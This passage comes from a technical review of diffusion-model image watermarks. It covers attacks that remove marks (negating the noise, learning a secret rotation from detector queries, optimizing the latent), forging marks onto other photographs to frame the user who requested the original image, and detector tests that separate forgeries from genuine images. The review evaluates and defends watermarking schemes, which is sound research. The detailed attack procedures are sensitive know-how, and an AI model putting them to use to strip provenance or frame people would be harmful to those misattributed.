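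The condition on the detector excludes hidden weaknesses. Lee and colleagues give the example of a detector that works normally but rejects any array containing a trace of the sum of two other marked arrays. An attacker could request two more images and remove the mark by adding a tiny amount of their summed noise to the target. The rotation would not prevent this, because the sum of two rotated arrays is the rotated sum of the originals.

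In tests, the defence made the boundary attack no more effective than white noise. It added about 1.1 seconds (8.5%) to the generation of each image and required about 1 gigabyte of memory for the matrix. This overhead grows with the square of the array size, so it is greater for larger models.

### A direction that no rotation hides

The proof overlooks an attack that requires no knowledge of the rotation. The attacker has the array $Y$ and can replace it with a small negative multiple of itself, $-\delta Y$. The detector then recovers

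$$(-\delta Y)A^\top=-\delta X$$

and every sign is wrong. This takes a distance only slightly greater than the length of the array, 128. White noise of that length changes just 25% of the signs, which the PRC code can tolerate. In the noise-only tests by Lee and colleagues, even white noise of length 200 failed to remove messages of 500 and 1,000 bits. At a budget just above 128, reversing the array therefore succeeds where white noise fails, although the theorem covers every budget.

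The proof lacks a check on how the attacker's change relates to the marked array. Undoing the rotation turns the change in an unpredictable direction, but it turns the marked array in the same way. A change that points directly against the array therefore still does so afterwards, unlike white noise, which has no such relationship to the array.

An attacker can benefit from this without reversing the mark completely. They can shrink the original array and add random noise, which leaves a share $p$ of the signs wrong at a distance of

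$$\sqrt d\,\sin(\pi p)$$

For 10% of the signs, this gives 40 instead of the 42 required for white noise, so the theorem is nearly right for small budgets. For 31%, it gives 106 instead of 188. The result looks like a poor match rather than a reversed mark, so a detector that also searches for reversed marks would not catch it.

Latent optimization makes large changes to the recovered noise. Müller and colleagues steer it towards the negative of the original. Negating an array before or after rotating it gives the same result, so an attacker can do this without knowing a secret rotation. The rotation protects against attackers who target particular signs, but not against one who pushes the whole array towards its negative or towards unrelated noise.

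### Learning the rotation from the detector

Lee and colleagues warned that an attacker might learn the rotation by testing which altered arrays the detector still accepts. Two of them, Lee and Chang, later demonstrated this. They argue that it is no longer realistic to assume attackers lack access to the detector, because companies are opening their detectors to the public.

Their attacker takes one marked array, adds different random noise to many copies and submits them all in one batch. The noise has a standard deviation of about

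$$\sigma=\tan(\pi\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the share of wrong signs that the detector tolerates. At this strength, an altered copy has on average exactly as many wrong signs as the detector allows, so small differences in the noise decide the verdict.

The attacker then keeps the noise from the copies that the detector rejected. Noise is more likely to cause a rejection if it is strong along the axes on which the detector reads the code's signs, so the rejected noise is not quite Gaussian in those directions. Independent component analysis, a standard method for finding the least Gaussian directions in data, recovers the axes, which together make up the secret rotation.

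The attack needs roughly $d^2$ queries, or 268 million for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Lee and Chang ran it in about 23 hours on five GPUs. They measured how closely each recovered axis matched the true one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and a random guess averages 0.008. The average score was 0.987 for a detector that tolerates 1% wrong signs, 0.915 for 10% and 0.871 for 30%.

The last figure is the most relevant to the PRC watermark, because the watermark's code tolerates about 31% errors. That figure means a typical recovered axis is about 29 degrees off. An attacker could use these axes to estimate which coded numbers are small, but much less precisely than without the rotation. Lee and Chang report how well they recovered the axes, but not how many marks they could then remove.

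The test must also have given the detector noise arrays directly instead of images. Its 268 million queries took 115 processor-hours, or about 1.5 milliseconds each, while generating one image on the same kind of system took 2.5 seconds. A public detector accepts only images, and generating 268 million of them would take one processor about 21 years. Even if an attacker divided the work among many machines and 1,000 accounts, each account would have to submit 268,000 images. Inversion errors would also make the detector's verdicts less informative.

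Lee and Chang's result disproves the claim that a fixed rotation remains secret when the detector is public, but it doesn't yet make the attack practical against an online service. The effort required is less of a deterrent than it looks, though, because the provider uses the same rotation for every image, so an attacker who recovers it once can use it against all of them and share it with others.

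A watermark can withstand an attacker who queries its detector only if its code withstands one who queries the decoder. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) studies codes with this property. Their guarantee limits how many signs the attacker may change but sets no minimum on the distortion this requires, so an attacker can still flip the signs of numbers near zero with little distortion.

### A new rotation for every image

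Lee and Chang's own scheme combines a permanent rotation with one that changes for each image. To mark an image, the provider

1. draws a random number $r$ and encodes it as a PRC pattern in the signs of the first half of the noise,
2. uses a secret key to turn $r$ into a second sign pattern, which it writes into the other half,
3. rotates the second half with a one-time matrix generated from $r$, and
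4. rotates the whole array with the permanent secret matrix.

The detector undoes the permanent rotation, reads $r$ from the first half, and uses it to undo the one-time rotation. It accepts the image only if it can read $r$ and the second pattern matches closely enough.

The second half must fail first when the attacker adds noise. The provider therefore allows fewer errors there than in the first half. If the tolerated shares are $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the difference has to satisfy

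$$\tau_1-\tau_2>\sqrt{\frac{\ln d\;\ln\ln d}{d}}$$

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, this comes to 3.7 percentage points. Lee and Chang measured tolerances of 31% and 26% when the second half carries a message. The second half then determines nearly every verdict. Since its rotation is new for each image, the verdicts on one image give almost no information about the signs of the next.

Lee and Chang conclude that an efficient attacker with batched detector access can do no better than white noise with a budget $\sqrt2$ times as large. The factor comes from dividing the array in two. An attacker may learn which directions belong to which half without learning the axes within either half, and can then use the entire budget on one half. White noise spreads evenly over both, so it needs $\sqrt2$ times the total length to do the same damage to that half.

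The theorem has the same gap as the earlier one. For Stable Diffusion XL, the noise has a length of 256, and a change just longer than that can flip every sign. White noise $\sqrt2$ times as long as the original flips only about 30% of the signs, which is below the tolerances of 37% and 34% that Lee and Chang measured, so the detector still finds the mark. The result is more convincing for small, blind changes than as a guarantee against every efficient attacker.

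The game also leaves out an attack that a real adversary would probably try. In Lee and Chang's version, the adversary finishes querying the detector before receiving the image to be cleaned. In practice, an attacker could make hundreds of altered versions of that image, submit them in one batch and keep one that the detector rejects, without knowing either rotation.

In Lee and Chang's tests of their scheme, the attack that had recovered the fixed rotation failed, with an average match of at most 0.01. Image quality was practically unchanged, with an FID of 63.8 compared with 63.5 without a watermark. After JPEG compression at quality 50, the detector still found the mark in 93% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The mark also survived Zhao and colleagues' regeneration attack at three strengths. Zhao and colleagues had tried that attack on Tree-Ring at one strength, and it failed there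 too.

To test removal, Lee and Chang reversed the signs of the smallest numbers in the noise, as in the original boundary attack. At a distortion of 30, this removed the mark from 8% of images, the same as white noise. When the mark carried a 512-bit message, the attack removed it from 19% of images and white noise from 17%. This confirms that the rotations hide the signs that are easy to reverse, but an attacker who knew about the rotations would choose a different method. Lee and Chang do not report tests against noise-reversing optimization or regeneration with fresh randomness, the most successful known removal attacks.

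The scheme needs about 1.3 gigabytes of memory for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 20 gigabytes for Stable Diffusion XL. Marking and checking an image together take 0.3 seconds on the smaller model and 3.1 seconds on the larger one, not counting generation and inversion.

### Attackers who adapt their queries

Lee and Chang describe how an adaptive attacker, who chooses new queries after seeing earlier verdicts, could probably defeat their scheme. The attacker would first send many noisy versions of one image to learn which directions the image's one-time rotation uses, then change the image only in the remaining directions. These changes leave the second half of the code intact, so the verdicts would depend on the first half and reveal the permanent rotation.

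Lee and Chang did not carry out this attack, and they estimate that the number of queries would still grow with $d^2$. They think a secure scheme would probably have to abandon the permanent rotation. But the detector would then need another way to identify each image's one-time rotation.

In the meantime, they suggest limiting queries per account, slowing down responses and watching for suspicious sequences. They expect these measures to work better against adaptive attackers, who must wait for earlier answers before sending new queries. But the attack they describe has only two stages, and the attacker could send each as a batch spread over many accounts. The number of queries is a bigger obstacle than the waiting.

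Restricting the detector to trusted users would make all these attacks harder, but it would also prevent ordinary people from checking images themselves. A provider that opens its detector should assume that attackers will query it too, so a proof that only covers attackers without detector access no longer applies.

### How secure is the code itself?

The removal proofs rely on the PRC code being indistinguishable from random signs. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* examined how much computation is needed to break that property at the code sizes image generators use. Cryptographers measure this computation in bits of security. Breaking a system with 128-bit security, a common standard, takes about $2^{128}$ operations, far more than any computer can perform.

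All three attacks in the paper assume the attacker has the code's public key. A PRC can have separate keys for writing and recognizing its patterns. With a public writing key, many companies could mark their images while only a regulator could check for the mark. A provider that both marks and checks its own images can keep both keys secret, in which case the attacks don't apply in the form described.

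The first attack recovers some of the secret parity checks from the public key. With three positions per check, the usual choice for images, it takes about $2^{22}$ (four million) operations, which any laptop can do. With seven positions, it takes about $2^{45}$. By the image scheme's own formula, these two settings give only 39 and 86 bits of security, so the scheme would fall short of 128 bits even without the new attack.

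The second attack exploits a flaw in how the software generates keys. Some keys force two positions in the noise to have the same sign, apart from the few errors the provider adds on purpose. An attacker with many marked images can measure how often those signs agree. When each check covers three positions, nearly every key has this weakness.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with three positions per check, the first attack detected 93% of marked images and the second 96%, with no false alarms. Both still worked when the attacker inverted the images with the autoencoder of a related model. These attacks break undetectability without removing the mark.

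The third attack, meant for removal, identifies the deliberate errors in a marked pattern so that an attacker can add new errors without correcting old ones. This takes between $2^{49}$ and $2^{57}$ operations for the image scheme. The researchers then altered the pixels of 100 images to push the recovered signs towards the opposite of the error-free pattern. The mark disappeared from 67% of the images when no pixel value could change by more than 3% of the full range, and from 96% when the limit was 6%.

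Breaking the code probably contributed little to these removals. The provider deliberately flips only about 2% of the signs, so an attacker who inverts the image already has almost the entire pattern and could aim directly at the opposite signs, essentially as Müller and colleagues do. The experiment is better evidence that optimization can remove the watermark, this time under a strict limit on visible change. A limit of 6% per pixel guarantees a PSNR of at least 24 decibels, higher than the 19 to 22 decibels at the end of Müller and colleagues' attack.

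Correcting how keys are generated would eliminate the second attack, and the researchers also recommend adding more deliberate errors. Using more positions per check would make the first attack harder but leave the watermark less tolerant of damage. Reaching 128 bits of security against the third attack would require a code of more than $2^{24}$ signs, about 17 million. Even the noise in Stable Diffusion 3.5 has only 262,144 numbers, too few by a factor of 64.

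### Distance in noise and distance in pictures

A small change to the noise does not reliably mean a small change to the picture, and a large one does not reliably ruin it, although the removal game depends on both assumptions. If the 14% of signs that a provider misreads in an unaltered image are due to random noise, the recovered array is about 60 away from the original, twice the largest distortion in Lee and Chang's removal tests, even though the picture has not changed.

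Regeneration moves the noise further. An array of normal length with 31% of its signs wrong is a distance of about 120 from the original. An attack that removes a PRC mark by regenerating the image has to cause an error of roughly this size, yet Bao and colleagues did so while keeping the picture similar. A budget of 10 or 30 in noise space excludes such an attack. A budget large enough to include it also allows white noise of the same length to remove the mark, so a proof that no attack can do much better than white noise offers little reassurance.

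Lee and Chang acknowledge that their games cover only changes to the noise. They treat inversion errors as additional white noise, which is reasonable when the errors are accidental. But an attacker who optimizes the picture can choose changes that inversion magnifies, and Lee and Chang say their proof does not cover such attacks.

Even ordinary edits can have this effect. In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) cropped images carrying the PRC watermark and enlarged them to their original size. The images looked intact, but about half the recovered signs were wrong, and the decoder consistently failed to read the code.

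Francati and colleagues also prove that no code made of signs can withstand random changes beyond this level. An attacker who can change half the signs at random can turn any pattern into a series of coin flips. A detector that still accepted the result would also accept ordinary unmarked noise. For codes whose symbols have $q$ possible values instead of two, the limit is

$$1-\frac1q$$

Simple codes can come arbitrarily close to the limit. The limit applies no matter how much computing power the provider has, and even if the provider accepts a fixed share of false alarms.

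Cropping moves many of the signs instead of destroying them, so it does not reach this limit in quite the same way as random noise. A detector that tries different crops and scales, as WIND's does, might recover some of them.

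## Can latent optimization put the mark on someone else's image?

Latent optimization can make an ordinary photograph pass as a provider's marked image. The attacker needs one image that the provider has marked and a public diffusion model, which can differ greatly from the provider's. In the main tests, this worked against Gaussian Shading for at least 95% of photographs, and the detector attributed them to the user who had requested the marked image. Tree-Ring is just as easy to forge on some models but much harder on others. Undetectability doesn't prevent forgery, because an attacker can copy a marked noise array without recognizing the pattern in it.

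### Two ways to copy a mark

Both forgery attacks work like the same groups' removal attacks, but with a different target. Müller and colleagues adjust the photograph's clean latent until it inverts to nearly the marked picture's noise, whereas their removal attack aims for the negative of that noise. The attacker runs every step on the proxy, so they need a complete diffusion model but never use the provider's.

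Jain and colleagues need only an autoencoder to put the mark on someone else's photograph. They change the photograph's pixels until the encoder maps it close to the marked picture's latent rather than a blank image's. The provider's inversion should then lead to the marked noise. A weaker penalty on visible change brings the photograph's latent closer to its target but alters the photograph more.

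Both attacks need just one marked picture. A provider that uses attribution will trace the forgery to the account that requested that picture, so attackers can frame Alice by using one she generated and published. Jain and colleagues used marked pictures made from short, simple prompts, because pictures with little fine detail show the mark more clearly. Attackers can request such a picture themselves, but to frame Alice they have to use whatever she has posted.

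### How often the forgeries passed

Müller and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy and tried to forge each mark on 100 photographs per target model. The table gives the percentage of these forgeries that the provider's detector accepted, at a false-positive rate of one in a million for Gaussian Shading and 1% for Tree-Ring.

| Target model | Gaussian Shading, after a third of the run | Gaussian Shading, end | Tree-Ring, after a third of the run | Tree-Ring, end |
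|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned proxy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100 | 100 | 72 | 99 |
| PixArt-Σ | 91 | 96 | 55 | 84 |
| FLUX.1 | 66 | 95 | 12 | 23 |

Whenever the detector accepted a Gaussian Shading forgery, it also identified the intended victim among 100,000 simulated users. The photographs changed about as much as in the removal attacks, with an LPIPS of about 0.16 after a third of the run and 0.25 at the end. This damage can be a bigger problem for a forger than for someone removing a mark, because anyone can compare a forged version of a famous news photograph with the original.

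Müller and colleagues attribute the low rate for Tree-Ring on FLUX.1 to the scheme's weaker signal and to the model's different architecture and autoencoder. Tree-Ring on FLUX.1 is still vulnerable to the averaging attack, which adds an estimated pattern to the photograph. With 5,000 pictures that shared a key, the attack forged the mark on 90% of images. With ten, it succeeded on 63% but left visible distortions. It never forged Gaussian Shading's mark, because each image had a new key.

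Two other groups have since rerun the optimization attack. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SemBind*, attacked Stable Diffusion 2.1, using either the same model or the closely related version 1.5 as the proxy. By the end of the run, the detector accepted every forgery of Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading, Gaussian Shading++ and the PRC watermark at a false-positive rate of one in a million. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, also attacked less closely related models. Their attack forged Gaussian Shading on 88% of images from FLUX.1 and 94% from Stable Diffusion 3, in a run two-thirds as long as Müller's.

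Jain and colleagues tried to forge watermarks on 200 photographs per setting, targeting Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. They succeeded with Tree-Ring on 79% to 94% of the photographs, depending on how much change they allowed, with RingID on all of them, with WIND on 98% to 100%, and with Gaussian Shading on 97% to 100%. LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, ranged from 0.17 to 0.38.

These rates are not directly comparable with Müller's. Jain and colleagues again set the cut-off at a p-value of 0.05 for every scheme except Gaussian Shading. For Tree-Ring, this gives a false-positive rate of about 3%, compared with 1% in Müller's test, but the effect on the results is probably modest. When Lee, Zhang and colleagues set the rate at 0.1%, a tenth of Müller's, the success rate at the same point in the run was 83% instead of 95% on Stable Diffusion XL and 73% instead of 78% on PixArt-Σ.

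A p-value threshold of 0.05 is far too weak to identify anyone with RingID or WIND. A provider that compared an image with RingID's 2,048 keys at this threshold would get about 100 matches by chance. WIND's detector requires a cosine similarity of about 0.5, while 5% of unrelated noise arrays exceed 0.013. Many of the forgeries may have passed the test by a wide margin, but the published success rates don't show whether a working service would have identified the victim.

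The target models were also closely related to the proxy, so the best comparison is with Müller's attack on the fine-tuned proxy. That attack forged Tree-Ring on 94% of images under the stricter test early in the run, with an LPIPS of 0.12. Jain and colleagues reached 79% to 80% at an LPIPS of 0.17. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that the autoencoder attack needs less computation but succeeds less often and damages images more. By PSNR, however, Jain's attack does less damage, at about 34 decibels compared with 24 for Müller's.

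### Reusing the noise with a new prompt

A forger who doesn't need to mark a particular photograph can skip optimization. Müller and colleagues invert the marked picture with the proxy, then use the recovered noise to generate a new picture from any prompt. This takes 30 seconds to two minutes, while a full optimization run takes 25 to 40 minutes. A forger can use this method to make a harmful picture look like Alice's work, but not to make a real photograph look generated.

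A stronger version of the attack tries three prompts. For Gaussian Shading, it also redraws the noise three times for each prompt, keeping the sign of every number and changing only its size. This preserves the message but gives the generator a different starting point. The table gives the percentage of marked pictures that yielded at least one successful forgery.

| Target model | Gaussian Shading, one attempt | Gaussian Shading, nine attempts | Tree-Ring, one attempt | Tree-Ring, three attempts |
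|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned proxy | 98.3 | 100 | 89.6 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 99.5 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 |
| PixArt-Σ | 93.4 | 100 | 87.5 | 99 |
| FLUX.1 | 65.6 | 88 | 12.8 | 35 |

For Tree-Ring on FLUX.1, if each attempt independently had a 12.8% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 34% of the time, close to the measured 35%. For Gaussian Shading, nine independent attempts with a 65.6% chance each would almost never all fail, yet 12% of the marked pictures yielded no forgery. Evidently, the mark is hard to copy from some pictures whatever the prompt, so a forger who fails repeatedly would do better to switch to another marked picture.

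Zhang and colleagues found that reusing the noise also forges the PRC watermark, in 93% to 95% of cases on Stable Diffusion 2.1. This method forged Gaussian Shading++ less often, in 57% to 91% of cases.

In September 2026, Tamim, Toufique and Islam, students and researchers at Northern University Bangladesh, reproduced the attack on a free online computing service. Their paper, *Forging Tree-Ring*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy to forge Tree-Ring marks from Stable Diffusion XL. The detector accepted all six genuinely marked images, none of the six unmarked ones and five of the six forgeries. Each forgery took less than six minutes to make. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the study is better evidence of how easy the attack is to run than of how often it works. All the images also shared one key, and the team used code released by Müller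 and colleagues, so an error in that code could affect both studies.

Tamim and colleagues also recorded the distance score that the detector computes before classifying an image. A lower score means a closer match to the key. The score averaged 1,097 for genuine images, 1,391 for forgeries and 1,624 for unmarked images. The forgery that failed scored 1,558, within the range of the unmarked images.

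Later attacks can put a mark on an existing picture without optimization. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025) presents Plug-and-Plant, which transfers the mark from a marked picture to a real or generated one while regenerating the second picture.

### Why an unrelated model works

A proxy often cannot recover the provider's actual noise. For a 512 × 512 pixel picture, FLUX.1 starts from 65,536 numbers and Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 16,384, so their noise arrays differ in size. The attack requires only that two pictures that invert to similar noise in the proxy also invert to similar noise in the provider's model.

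Müller and colleagues tested this condition by reusing noise across all 49 pairings of seven models. Marks transferred almost perfectly between related models, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and also transferred well between models that different groups had trained from scratch on different pictures. To investigate why, they encoded 100 photographs with each model's autoencoder and compared the latents. Forgery tended to work better when the latents were similar, and some supposedly independent models turned out to share an autoencoder. Common Canvas, for example, appears to use the one from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

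Similar autoencoders are only part of the explanation. Marks transfer easily between Mitsua Diffusion One and Common Canvas, even though their autoencoders produce quite different latents. Forgery was also near-perfect despite the differences between the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion XL and version 2.1. Another likely reason is that all these models keep the picture's layout in their latents, so an edge in one corner affects the same corner of the recovered noise.

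The detector's tolerance also helps the forger. Gaussian Shading decides each message bit by a majority vote among $n$ copies. If a share $q$ of the signs is right and the errors are independent, the share of correct message bits is about

$$\Phi\!\left(2\sqrt n\,\big(q-\tfrac12\big)\right)$$

At the end of Müller's optimization attack, forgeries for Stable Diffusion XL matched 93% of the message bits on average. With 64 copies of each bit, this takes only about 59% correct signs. On FLUX.1, where each bit had 256 copies, forgeries matched 81% of the bits, which takes about 53%. A forger can reach the detector's threshold of 71% of the message with an extremely poor copy of the noise, because 53.5% correct signs are enough with 64 copies and less than 52% with 256.

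The PRC watermark tolerates fewer wrong signs. Each of its parity checks combines three signs, so by a similar calculation its detector needs about 67% correct signs for a false-positive rate of one in a million. A copy as poor as those from Stable Diffusion XL would fail. This fits the observation by Lee, Zhang and colleagues that the PRC watermark resists forgery unless the proxy and target are the same model. They credit the randomness of its patterns, but a forger can copy a pattern without recognizing it. The proxy and target also don't have to be the same model. When Zhang and colleagues used version 1.5 as a proxy for version 2.1, forgeries matched 99.98% of Gaussian Shading's message bits, which implies about 72% correct signs, enough for the PRC detector as well.

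Lee, Zhang and colleagues argue that a mismatch between the models sets a limit on how faithfully anyone can forge a mark. Their theorem says that the mean squared error of a forger who obtains $R$ bits of information per number is at least

$$D_{\mathrm{irr}}+\sigma^2\cdot 2^{-2(R-I_{\mathrm{pen}})},\qquad I_{\mathrm{pen}}=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{D_{\mathrm{irr}}}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $D_{\mathrm{irr}}$ measures the mismatch. The bound cannot be right as stated. For a forger with no information ($R=0$), it gives $\sigma^2+2D_{\mathrm{irr}}$, yet an array of zeros has an error of only $\sigma^2$.

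They measured a larger error when the proxy and target models differed. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy, the error for Gaussian Shading was 0.53 when the target was the same model, 1.24 for Stable Diffusion XL and 1.55 for FLUX.1. Two unrelated arrays would give about 2. The researchers use such differences to spot forgeries. But a forger doesn't need a faithful copy, and the detector accepted most Gaussian Shading forgeries on all three models.

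The attacker chooses the proxy, so a low success rate with one proxy offers a provider little assurance. Lee, Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3, which has sixteen latent channels, as a proxy against version 2.1, which has four. When they reused the noise, the detector accepted 97% of the Tree-Ring forgeries and 99% of the Gaussian Shading ones. Fine-tuning a public model doesn't prevent forgery either. When Müller and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, forgeries scored worse at first, but the scores levelled off after about 4,000 training steps, and the average was still good enough to pass.

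### Why stricter thresholds do not help

A stricter threshold makes accidental matches rarer, but a forgery matches because someone copied the mark. With 100,000 users, Gaussian Shading requires 71% of the bits to match for a false-positive rate of one in a million, and only 79% for a rate of one in ten quadrillion ($10^{-16}$). At the end of Müller's attack, the average forgery exceeded 79% on all four models, matching 99% of the bits on the fine-tuned proxy, 93% on Stable Diffusion XL, 88% on PixArt-Σ and 81% on FLUX.1.

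A much higher threshold would reject more forgeries, but also many genuine images that someone has edited. To reject the average forgery for Stable Diffusion XL, the provider would have to require more than 93% of the bits to match. Genuine images with salt-and-pepper noise match about 94% on average, so many of them would fail. Müller and colleagues compared their forgeries with genuine marked images that had undergone JPEG compression, noise, a change in brightness, a 3-degree rotation, or cropping and rescaling. On both models they tested, the fine-tuned proxy and PixArt-Σ, the scores overlapped so much that no threshold could separate the forgeries from the edited images. Cropping and rotation lowered the scores of genuine images the most.

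Zhang and colleagues explain that the overlap is hard to avoid because the mark exists only in the initial noise. Both an ordinary edit and a forgery reach the detector as marked noise with errors in it, so a detector that only counts errors can't distinguish the two.

On FLUX.1, a stricter threshold might reject most of these forgeries, since they match 81% of the bits on average, well below genuine images after most common edits. But this would protect only against attackers with a poorly matched proxy. Forgeries made with a closer model match 99% or more of the bits, and the weights of FLUX.1 itself are public.

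Switching to another sampler doesn't solve the problem. Müller and colleagues found that their attack was less effective when the provider used the DPM sampler instead of DDIM, but the provider's own detection also became weaker. On Stable Diffusion XL, the average p-value of genuine Tree-Ring images rose from about $10^{-21}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$. The provider would then have to loosen its threshold to keep recognizing edited images, which would help forgers again.

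### Is a lasting mark easier to copy?

Jain and colleagues suggest that a strong signal is harder to erase but easier to copy. They reason that a scheme with many possible patterns needs a stronger signal to tell them apart. At first sight, their results support this. The ranges in the table cover both target models and all attack strengths.

| Scheme | Forged (%) | Removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 79–94 | 94–99 |
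| Gaussian Shading | 97–100 | 11–70 |
| WIND | 98–100 | 0 |
| RingID | 100 | 0 |

However, the number of patterns does not explain the order. Gaussian Shading normally carries 256 bits, while RingID's 2,048 keys amount to 11 bits and WIND's 100,000 arrays to about 17. If more patterns made a mark harder to remove, Gaussian Shading would have been the hardest of the three to remove, but it was easier than the other two. The lenient test for RingID and WIND may have contributed, because a detector that accepts weak evidence makes a mark easier to forge and harder to remove. It can't be the whole explanation, since the same test was used for Tree-Ring, which was the easiest to remove.

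The zeros also depend on the attack. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, reversing the noise removed nearly every RingID mark. Müller's results contradict the suggested trade-off more directly, because after a third of the run, Gaussian Shading was easier than Tree-Ring both to forge and to remove on Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-Σ.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues used the same attack to forge Tree-Ring and its stronger successor, RingID. The table gives the percentage of forgeries that passed at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

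| Target model | Tree-Ring | RingID |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 83 | 100 |
| PixArt-Σ | 73 | 85 |
| FLUX.1 | 14 | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 63 | 0 |

RingID's stronger signal made it easier to copy than Tree-Ring on Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-Σ, but RingID was almost impossible to copy on FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. The detectors may explain this reversal. RingID's test measures the distance to fixed, large key values, so a faint copy fails even if it has the right shape. Tree-Ring's p-value accounts for the overall strength of the recovered noise, so a fainter copy can pass.

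A narrower version of the trade-off does hold for the detector's error tolerance. Accepting more errors enlarges the region of latents that count as marked, which makes the mark harder to remove and easier to forge. In an example from Müller and colleagues, doubling Gaussian Shading's message to 512 bits would lower the required match from 71% to 65% at the same false-positive rate, if the number of copies of each bit stayed the same. The PRC watermark tolerates fewer errors than Gaussian Shading. That makes it harder to forge with a poorly matched proxy, but Bao and colleagues needed only a quarter as much re-noising to hide it.

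## Can a provider tell a forged mark from a genuine one?

A provider can often recognize a forgery if the forger used a model very different from the provider's, because the noise recovered from the forged image is a poor copy of the original. This check requires the provider to know the original noise, and it becomes unreliable when the forger has the provider's own model or when someone has compressed or cropped a genuine image. Other defences tie the mark to what the picture shows, or let creators prove that they know the seed, the number from which software generates the initial noise. Attackers can get around the content checks, and seed-based proofs help only if the creator comes forward.

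### The error a forger adds

Even when a provider inverts its own unaltered image, the recovered noise differs from the original noise. A forger adds further errors by estimating the noise with a proxy model and building a new image from that estimate. *Hidden in the Noise* reported an early version of this effect. Noise recovered with the provider's model matched the original noise much better than noise from an imitation made with another version of Stable Diffusion 2.

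Lee, Zhang and colleagues measured the difference for several models. The table gives the mean squared error per number for Gaussian Shading. Two unrelated arrays would have an error of about 2.

| Target model | Genuine image | Forged with Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Forged with Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.26 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.43 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
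| PixArt-Σ | 0.48 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.40 | 1.55 | 1.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.57 | 1.51 | 1.00 |

They argue that this gap is unavoidable and try to prove it with the lower bound on a forger's error described earlier. Under that bound, the error stays above the mismatch term $D_{\mathrm{irr}}$ however much information the forger obtains. This term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the distributions that the target model and the proxy infer from a marked image. The derivation assumes that both distributions are Gaussian with the same variance, so only their means differ.

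The bound is too high because it adds the divergence, which is a total over the whole array, to the error, which is an average per number. Under the paper's assumptions, if the two models' means differ by a mean square of only 0.01 per number and each of the 16,384 numbers has a variance of 1, the divergence is 82. The bound would then put the forger's error above 82, although guessing zero everywhere gives an error of 1. Lee, Zhang and colleagues call their framework an abstraction, and the evidence for a gap comes from their measurements.

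Model mismatch isn't the only cause of the higher error in forgeries. Two identical models have a $D_{\mathrm{irr}}$ of zero by definition, yet forgeries made with the provider's own model had an error 0.32 higher than genuine images on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.43 higher on Stable Diffusion 3. The difference probably comes from the forger's additional inversion. A forger could reduce it by inverting more accurately, for instance with the prompt they used to request the marked image.

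### Measuring the angle and the local covariance

Lee, Zhang and colleagues built two tests on this gap. Both compare the recovered noise $\hat z_T$ with the original noise $z_T$ before the provider checks for the mark. One measures the angle between the arrays:

$$\theta=\arccos\frac{\langle z_T,\hat z_T\rangle}{\|z_T\|\,\|\hat z_T\|}$$

Large arrays of Gaussian noise all have nearly the same norm, so almost all the useful information is in their direction. If the recovered noise has the same spread as ordinary noise, an error of $e$ corresponds to a cosine of $1-e/2$ between the recovered and original noise. On Stable Diffusion XL, the noise recovered from genuine images is about 38 degrees from the original, and the noise recovered from forgeries is about 68 degrees from it. Unrelated noise would be at 90 degrees.

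The other test looks for local distortion. It divides the array into a grid of patches and computes a covariance matrix for each, which records how much the values in the patch vary and how they vary together. The distance between the original matrix $P$ and the recovered matrix $\hat P$ is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \ln^2\lambda_i}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $P^{-1}\hat P$. They show by what factor the variance has changed in different directions, so an unchanged patch scores zero. The test averages the five patches that changed most.

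According to a theorem in the paper, the two tests together separate forged from genuine images almost perfectly as the arrays get larger. The proof assumes that a genuine image's original noise can be recovered almost exactly, but the measured errors imply angles of 27 degrees or more between the recovered and original noise.

### Results for six schemes

The experiments covered Tree-Ring, RingID, Gaussian Shading and three newer schemes, HSTR, HSQR and TAG. Like Tree-Ring and RingID, HSTR and HSQR write patterns into the Fourier transform of the noise. TAG extends Gaussian Shading with a second mark for locating edits. Lee, Zhang and colleagues made 1,000 forgeries per setting by reusing the noise with a new prompt, and used optimization to forge marks on 100 photographs.

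The table gives the range of AUC across the six schemes. AUC is the probability that a test scores a random forgery as more suspicious than a random genuine image. The optimization results are from the end of the run.

| Attack | Proxy and target | Angle test | Covariance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused noise | Different models | 0.911–1.000 | 0.832–1.000 |
| Reused noise | Both Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.955–0.983 | 0.929–0.968 |
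| Reused noise | Both Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.919–0.981 | 0.804–1.000 |
| Optimization | Different models | 1.000 | 0.929–1.000 |
| Optimization | Both Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.968–0.999 | 0.905–0.971 |

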